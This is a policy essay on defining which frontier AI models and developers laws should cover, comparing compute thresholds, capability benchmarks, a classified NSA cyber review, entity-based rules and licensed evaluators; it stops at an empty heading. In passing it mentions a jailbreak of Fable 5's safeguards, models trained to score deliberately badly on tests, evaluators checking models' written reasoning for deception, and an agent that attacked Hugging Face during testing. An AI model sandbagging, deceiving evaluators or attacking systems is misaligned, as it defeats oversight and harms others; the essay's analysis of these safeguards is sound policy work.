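Legislators regulate frontier models because some of them may help a user build a weapon or break into a computer network. Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. A capability threshold avoids the need for a proxy by applying the duty to any model that can give such help, however its developer trained it.

The main advantage of capability thresholds is that they treat similarly capable models alike. Under a compute threshold, Maldonado notes, two models with identical capabilities may face different rules, for instance because one developer distilled its model from a larger one. No model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration chose that threshold, but Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. A capability threshold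 could exempt any of these that turn out to be harmless.

Computer clusters made the American supercomputer controls ineffective. A rule about what a buyer could compute would have covered clusters from the start, although officials would have had to estimate each buyer's total computing power instead of reading one machine's specifications.

Capability thresholds are harder to apply, because a developer usually has to finish a model before testing it, and experts dispute whether the tests are reliable enough to base a legal duty on. Supporters also disagree about whether to measure a model against its strongest rivals or against a fixed list of dangerous abilities. The US government has built a classified benchmark.

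### Comparing a model with the best of its time

A relative definition covers whichever models are currently near the front of the field. The AI Act's test of high-impact capabilities is relative, because Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced ones, but it does not specify which models count as the most advanced. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) is more precise. It proposes independent audits for developers of frontier systems, meaning those whose performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

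Suppose a single score could capture a model's general capability. The best model scores 100 in January 2026, and the best score rises by 20 points a year. Suppose also that any model scoring 105 or more can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. In January 2027, one developer releases a model that scores 110.

| Date | Best score | One-year rule covers | Is the 110 model covered by the one-year rule? | Is it covered by a fixed line at 105? |
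|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 120 | 100 and above | Yes | Yes |
| July 2027 | 130 | 110 and above | Only just | Yes |
| January 2028 | 140 | 120 and above | No | Yes |

The relative rule covers developers within a year of the leader, so it keeps up with the field without amendment. It covers few developers as long as few stay that close. This suits a legislature that only wants to monitor the newest models.

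If the law defines duties relative to the state of the art, a developer's duties depend on its competitors. A company planning a training run doesn't know how good its rivals' models will be when the run ends. Regulators would also have to decide whether the state of the art includes models that companies use only internally, which outsiders cannot test.

The one-year rule's coverage would also depend on the pace of progress. If the best score rose by 40 points in a year, the rule would cover much weaker models, up to 40 points below the leader. If progress stopped, the rule would cover every developer that caught up, and none would later fall outside it.

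The most serious problem with the relative rule is that by January 2028 (the table's last row), the developer no longer has any duties, even though its model can still guide a novice through making the pathogen. The rule also exempts every new model scoring between 105 and 119, just as more companies are developing models with this dangerous ability.

Defenders of relative definitions can reply that regulating one more developer achieves little when a malicious user can get the same help from older models. This argument is strong if some of those models are free to download, because nobody can recall them. It is weaker if they are all commercial services whose developers added safeguards while the rule covered them, because the first new developer without safeguards would then be the easiest source of help.

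Some abilities also stop being dangerous sooner than others. Skill at finding software flaws becomes less threatening once defenders have used the same skill to find and repair them. No equally quick repair exists for a new pathogen, so a relative definition fits cyber risks better than biological ones.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and update it regularly. The definition is meant to identify both the models at the current frontier and those that pose the greatest future risks. These are the same models at first, but the two groups begin to differ as dangerous abilities become common, and a legislature then has to choose which group to cover.

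### Naming the dangerous abilities

An absolute definition lists dangerous abilities and covers every model that has one, even if many other models have it too. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, uses such a list in part of its scheme. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, government reviewers would check whether a model makes serious cyberattacks possible or could "assist" with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The list does not by itself settle who must submit a model, because the Commerce Department would write the regulations on covered models.

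An absolute list of dangerous abilities can go out of date when a model acquires one that nobody thought to include. The list will also cover more models as ordinary models improve. That is appropriate while the listed abilities remain dangerous, but the list needs revising if society has built up defences against them.

A usable capability threshold has to specify how much help a model gives, to whom, and compared with what they could manage without it. The word "assist" is too broad on its own, because even a chemistry textbook can assist with a weapon. American frontier statutes define only the harm they are meant to prevent, so someone still has to work out which abilities could lead to it.

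### When the developer draws the line

Developers currently do much of that work. Under the EU's Code of Practice, each signatory defines its own risk tiers by what a model can do. Maldonado lists risk frameworks among the duties that American frontier laws impose.

Developers are well placed to set capability thresholds because they see new abilities first, know their models best, and can revise the thresholds without waiting for a legislature. Several companies working on the problem may also find better answers than one regulator would.

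The weakness of letting companies set their own capability thresholds is that a stricter threshold puts a company at a disadvantage. Suppose one developer tightens security once its model gives a novice substantial help with a known pathogen, while another waits until its model can improve on an expert's work. A model that could help the novice but not improve on the expert's work would trigger safeguards only at the first company. Either company could also raise its threshold as its next model approached it, and competition would give it a reason to do so.

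Publishing thresholds lets outsiders compare them across companies and notice changes, but it does not prove that a company tested its model properly. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. The auditors they propose would compare a company's practices with its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice, and could choose their own measures. That freedom matters because an auditor who checked only whether a company had kept to its own threshold would have to approve the company even if the threshold was very lax.

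The White House has recently leaned further towards self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that they agreed to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to accept audits. Trump called this "self-policing". In December the companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The milestones Reuters lists are dates and procedures, and none sets a common capability level at which a safeguard must begin.

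### A benchmark run by the NSA

The third design takes the test away from the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, gave agencies 60 days to create the following process:

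1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
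4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

Participation is voluntary, and under its terms the executive order does not authorise a mandatory licence. Companies that stay out may still be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden.

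Under this design, the developer doesn't choose the test, and officials can make it harder as models and defences improve, without amending a statute or going through public rule-making. But the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was outstanding at biology and mediocre at hacking could fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers could decline to take part, officials could write narrow criteria, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

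### Nineteen days in June

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could also act without a benchmark. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

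National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Both products used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some safeguards lifted.

Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had a stake in the matter. The company said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials seemed worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

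The government lifted the controls about 19 days later. In a statement on 1 July, Anthropic traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found the bypass (MLex, 2026). Anthropic began gradually restoring Fable 5, and the government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations.

The dispute depended on two questions that any capability threshold has to settle. The first is whether to compare a model's abilities with those of other models. Anthropic argued that an ability other models already have is no reason to withdraw this one, but under an absolute threshold that comparison would be irrelevant. The second is whether to judge a model with or without its safeguards. The European Commission ignores safeguards when it decides whether a model has systemic risk, so it would probably classify Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike. But a concern about a jailbreak assumes that working safeguards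 make a difference.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Two weeks after the suspension, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only" because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. The think tank, which leans towards the Democrats, concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

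### The framework nobody outside has read

The administration announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework for the reviews. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The rest of the framework is unclassified, but the White House declined to publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

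The next day officials briefed a handful of companies. The officials encouraged them to submit models close to public release instead of early versions, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Firms that were not invited still did not know what the framework contained. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that these firms might not volunteer because they knew too little about it.

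SmarterX, a site that summarises AI news, relays reports from Axios, Reuters and Bloomberg that the framework covers only closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. To be covered, a model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are reportedly exempt, including Meta's Llama and apparently Chinese models.

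If these reports are right, the framework combines a relative test with an absolute one. That makes sense for a scheme meant to give defenders a head start, since they need one only against abilities that attackers don't yet have. The exemption for open-weight models is harder to justify by capability. Nobody can withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it, so a review before release would matter more for it than for a closed one.

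In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that, under the framework, neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

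### For and against a secret line

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark itself. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) adds that detailed hacking benchmarks could help malicious developers improve their own systems. Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on the exact test questions.

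The government may have further reasons for secrecy. A Semafor commentary suggests that the reviews give it early knowledge of offensive and defensive cyber abilities, which any state would want to keep private. It also offers a more mundane explanation, that testing is still too immature for officials to have much of a standard to hide.

These arguments do not cover everything the administration has withheld. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to American export controls. For decades, the government published the thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, and classified its assessment methods. A company could work out its obligations without knowing how officials tested anything.

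The comparison is imperfect, because a manufacturer can read a key length off a design, while a developer may learn how well its model can hack only by testing it. But officials could describe the abilities that trigger a review, such as breaking into well-defended systems without human help, and keep the test questions secret. De Mooy also suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, so that a developer could predict before a training run ends whether to expect a review. Officials could publish the time limit for a review and what happens if it expires, since neither would help an attacker.

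A secret threshold favours the companies that have seen it. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller laboratories did not know the threshold or which "trusted partners" would get the most powerful models early. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations have early access, and there are no published criteria for joining them.

Errors are also harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, act as independent assessors, while cleared officials keep the final decision. The public has also lost a source of evidence. According to the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*,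 the Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and Congress began asking why in August.

Secrecy is a particular problem for a threshold that is supposed to keep up with technology. Anyone can tell that a compute threshold is out of date by counting the models above it. If the NSA let its benchmark fall behind, or raised it so far that it covered almost no models, the companies briefed on it might notice, but nobody else could.

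A voluntary scheme can work with a secret threshold because no company is fined for crossing it, but a binding duty could not reasonably depend on one. The American AI Security Act would make NSA reviews compulsory and give the agency 30 days for each, with a possible 30 more. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The bill would probably produce a public threshold even if the NSA's tests stayed classified, because the Commerce Department would have to define the covered models by regulation, and American agencies normally publish their regulations.

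## The case for regulating the largest developers and licensing independent evaluators

Compute and capability thresholds both require someone to classify each model. A law can instead put duties on any company above a certain size, covering all of its work on advanced AI. The fullest argument for this design is Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, later advised the White House on AI and then joined OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

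### Why cover companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that models change much faster than the companies at the frontier. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a far smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it was almost certainly below the compute threshold California had been considering. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier companies in the United States, and they think legislators without technical training can follow changes in a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods.

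They compare AI with banking and medicines. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, which works because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its own processes fail, so the law regulates the bank itself. AI developers resemble banks in this respect because they continue to modify their models, monitor how people use them and guard them against theft.

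Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a company's AI. Two models can be riskier together than apart, for example if a capable autonomous agent lacks dangerous biological knowledge but a weaker model has it. A rule for companies can cover all of these dangers. It also avoids the problem of deciding when an updated model becomes a new one, because the developer can report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its models.

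The best argument for regulating the largest developers is that it doesn't discourage them from looking for dangerous abilities. If discovering such an ability triggers a law's duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. A company that already has the duties because of its size can't avoid them by not looking.

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Total spending is fairly easy to check because outside auditors already examine large companies' accounts. The share that goes to AI research is harder to determine, because a company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and it has to decide how to divide the cost. A billion dollars also buys more for a developer with cheaper chips or better methods, and inflation lowers its real value over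 time.

A developer might try to avoid regulation by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking regulators already treat companies under common control as one. Such a split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

### How laws combine size with compute

Legislators have mostly used company size as a second test after compute. According to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*, California and New York use both compute and revenue to separate large developers from small ones. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year.

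The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced as H.R. 9925 in July, has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. A company's affiliates count towards the dollar thresholds.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
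| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

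The middle tier's thresholds are lower than they look, averaging about $333 million a year in spending, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause, and about $17 million a year in revenue.

Three hypothetical companies show where these tests work and where they fail. Suppose a firm with 20 employees spends $30 million and 5 × 10^24 FLOP training a small model to imitate the answers of a much stronger one. It has no duties under SB 53, the FRONTIER Act or the $1 billion clause, however dangerous its model is. The FRONTIER Act's only provision for such copies is that an emergency order suspending a model also extends to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But the order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them, so an independent imitator would probably not be covered.

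How much this matters depends on how far a small firm can get by imitation alone. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, in the summer of 2026, and observers suspected it of learning from Anthropic's Claude, a practice called distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges that this happened but explains little of the model's strength, since K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it very large. Ball also thinks distillation doesn't fully explain K3's performance, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Both are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that making a strong copy still takes a lot of resources.

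Suppose a laboratory has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. It has spent $4 billion over three years, including $1.5 billion last year, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that only its own staff use. The $1 billion clause covers it. The FRONTIER Act leaves it in the lowest tier because the higher ones require revenue as well as spending. It doesn't have to publish a report until it releases a model, so its main remaining duty is to report incidents. The Commerce Secretary could suspend its work in an emergency but would have little information to act on. The laboratory's tier might even depend on whether interest counts as revenue, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues" and a laboratory with $1 billion in the bank could earn more than $50 million in interest over three years.

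This gap is serious because the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July was still being tested. Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act would easily close it. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would likewise apply to a developer of very large models with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

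The last company is a cloud provider with $80 billion in annual revenue. It spends $4 billion a year on its own models, and its best one, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is mediocre. The FRONTIER Act puts it in the top tier with the leading developers. If it had trained that model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have no duties under either statute, but the $1 billion clause would still cover it. Covering the company seems worthwhile even though its model is weak, because a company that spends $4 billion a year is trying to catch up, and a regulator would want to know about its safety practices before it does. The company can also easily afford the paperwork.

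A draft statute by Ball uses another measure of size, 25 million monthly users in the United States. This measure would miss a laboratory that has no customers. It would also undercount the users of a developer that lets people download its models, because it includes only people who log in to the developer's own system or send it requests.

### A fixed outcome and licensed evaluators

Company size can determine who has duties, but it doesn't determine how anybody should test a model. The FRONTIER Act puts a goal in the statute and leaves the tests to outside evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations. The goal is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets up the following process:

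1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules.
2. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan. It has to describe its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will get problems corrected, and the qualifications of its staff.
3. The Under Secretary grants a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
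4. Each very large developer hires a licensed evaluator and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The evaluator reports at least every six months, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
5. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.

The evaluator must also examine how the company uses its models internally. If new abilities or other information invalidate an earlier finding, the evaluator must send a further report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

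The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if the evaluator departs seriously from its plan or is no longer independent. The same applies if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had recommended suitable corrections and the developer failed to make them. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if changes in technology have made the evaluator's methods obsolete. For example, if an evaluator looks for deception by reading the reasoning that a model writes down, and newer models stop writing it down, the evaluator would have to find another method or lose its licence, and Congress would not have to amend the law.

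The threat of losing its licence gives an evaluator a stronger incentive to keep up than the phrase "state of the art" does in the GDPR or the AI Act, because its income depends on the licence. But the Under Secretary has to notice that a method is obsolete, which takes much of the expertise that the government hoped to get from the evaluators. Revoking a licence could also leave a developer without an evaluator if only a few exist. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the market has enough evaluators and how independent they are.

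The developer chooses its evaluator, and there are so few very large developers that losing one client could ruin an evaluator. The threat of losing its licence has to outweigh the pressure to please the developer almost alone, because the bill protects evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the victim proves wilful misconduct. The goal is also hard to apply. An evaluator has to weigh a model's benefits against the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can yet estimate reliably, so two competent evaluators could disagree about the same model.

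### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The bill would also require outside evaluation, but with much less control over the evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Yet in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft, Anthropic had asked governments and industry to set such standards.

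The two bills also differ on who can stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model with a provisional order that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The developer generally cannot go to court until there is a final order.

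Under Anthropic's draft, the department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to stop a developer. It would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) reports that the department would also have to explain why a milder measure would not work. Hashim reports that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

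Much of the reaction was hostile. Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad", according to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The same post quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thinks the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, partly because it limits what states can do. Both bills would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

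Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable". He praised it for giving evaluators better access to information than the FRONTIER Act and for employing them on a continuing basis. He also saw a respectable reason for weaker government powers, because the powers to write rules and halt models are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Something similar happened to Anthropic in June, when the government forced it to suspend two models. But Bullock regards licensing as the bare minimum, because without it he expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

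Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court order as a protection against abuse and compared it to emergency procedures for workplace safety. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The company also promised proposals on evaluators' qualifications and was considering how to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones.

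The case for a court is reasonable after what happened in June, although the FRONTIER Act's hearings and time limits already address part of the problem. The case against licensing is much weaker. Under Anthropic's draft, nobody could remove an evaluator whose tests were out of date, so keeping up with the technology would depend on the evaluators' goodwill and on developers choosing demanding evaluators.

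David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned that a lower threshold for frontier AI could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). His objection supports adding a test of developer size, which can exempt start-ups even when the threshold for models is low.

### Small and open-weight developers

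A law that covers only the largest companies assumes that the most dangerous abilities stay with them for a useful length of time. Open-weight models provide a way to measure how long, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly sold closed model had first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real lag could be longer, because closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

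Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

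If the largest developers have to test for and report new hacking abilities, software companies have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model that has them. They need the time, because Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The extra time helps less in biology, where defences take longer to build. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was only months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology requests in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

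The lag also affects how quickly evaluators should report. An evaluator that reported only every six months, the minimum frequency in the FRONTIER Act, could report an ability after an open-weight model had already matched it. The duty to send further reports within seven days therefore matters more than the regular schedule.

Open-weight releases could even weaken the duties of the companies that the bill covers. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk refers in part to help with weapons "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that its model's help no longer counts once a free model gives the same help. Another clause excludes publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The drafters seem to have wanted to block the developer's argument, but they did so only in that second clause.

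Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their design would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and think the largest developers would still need rules because new risks would keep appearing there first. That is a good reason to regulate the largest developers, but it leaves the biological risk from smaller ones mostly unaddressed. Size is not always the obstacle, since Amazon would exceed any of these dollar thresholds. For Moonshot and Z.ai, the bigger difficulty may be whether an American regulator can enforce anything against them.

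### Why some lawyers still prefer compute

In their part of the Institute for Law & AI's April 2025 comments on California's draft report, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo prefer compute thresholds to developer-size thresholds, at least for now and in combination with other measures. They want a test that corresponds to the risk and that a company can measure and a regulator can verify. They think compute meets these criteria better because the special problems of advanced AI come from the models and not from their creators, "who vary considerably". The models trained with the most compute are also the most likely to develop unexpected abilities and to reach many users.

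They agree that compute thresholds are hard to evade, and they think the thresholds are clear enough for companies to plan around, because companies' compute totals usually differ by large factors and few developers will be close to the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues also value compute thresholds because they spare small firms. That protection weakens as chips get cheaper, and a revenue or spending test then becomes useful.

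Arnold and Bernardo disagree with Ball and Ramakrishnan less than their starting points suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept a compute trigger for company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step, and Arnold and Bernardo recommend lighter duties or exemptions for small businesses. Their comments also suggest a remedy for the cloud provider with the mediocre model. A law could let a developer apply for release from some duties after its model had been in use for months without materially increasing a particular risk.

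## Does training compute still predict capability?

Arnold and Bernardo's preference for compute thresholds depends on the claim that the models trained with the most compute are the most capable. This was roughly true in 2023, when the Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP as its threshold and EU negotiators settled on 10^25. It is no longer reliable near the American threshold. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and often used far less. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The EU's lower threshold probably still covers the leading models, but it also covers a growing number of weaker ones.

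### How many models the thresholds cover

Most developers keep their compute totals secret, so the best public counts are estimates. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It listed another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might not be. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, had estimates above 10^26. The Opus figure is speculative, and the true one could be from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. No newer count from Epoch AI seems to be available.

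Epoch AI calculates a model's training compute directly when the developer has published enough about its size, data or hardware. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The estimates are also not evidence that compute predicts scores, because the method relies on that being true.

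In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranged from 61 under pessimistic assumptions about investment to 528 under optimistic ones. The projection counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, count as one model. A law that treated every version separately would cover more models. For the EU's threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast based on Epoch's data, gives 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

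The median projection assumes that the compute in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. Anthropic's training compute has apparently grown more slowly than outsiders expected. In March 2025 the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). Most of its 2026 models were still under 10^26. If other developers did the same, the figure of 30 models by January 2027 is too high, and the American threshold is going out of date mainly because capable models fall below it. The problem of hundreds of harmless models exceeding it would come later.

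### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Suppose that training a model with a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025, and that better methods cut this amount threefold every year. It would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 1.1 × 10^25 by the start of 2027, then drop below 10^25 about five weeks later. A model below the EU threshold could then have an ability that, in early 2025, only a model above the American threshold could have had.

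A threefold yearly rate is near the middle of the estimates that Epoch AI cited in 2025, which range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Nobody seems to have published a measured rate for 2026. The table also shows half and double the threefold rate.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed at the start of 2027 | When it drops below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (half) | 4.4 × 10^25 | September 2030 |
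| 1.8-fold (lowest estimate) | 3.1 × 10^25 | December 2028 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | February 2027 |
| 5.3-fold (highest estimate) | 3.6 × 10^24 | May 2026 |
| 6-fold (double) | 2.8 × 10^24 | April 2026 |

The date moves by more than four years depending on the rate, so a legislature can't set a compute threshold in advance and know how long it will last. Estimates of the rate differ partly because researchers compare different models. A model that was trained inefficiently is easier to match with less compute than one that was trained efficiently, so estimates that include inefficient models are higher.

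At the threefold rate, a developer staying just under a fixed line of 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 could train a model about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP two years earlier. That is about twice the estimated training compute of Grok-3, the largest known run at the time.

### The break in 2026

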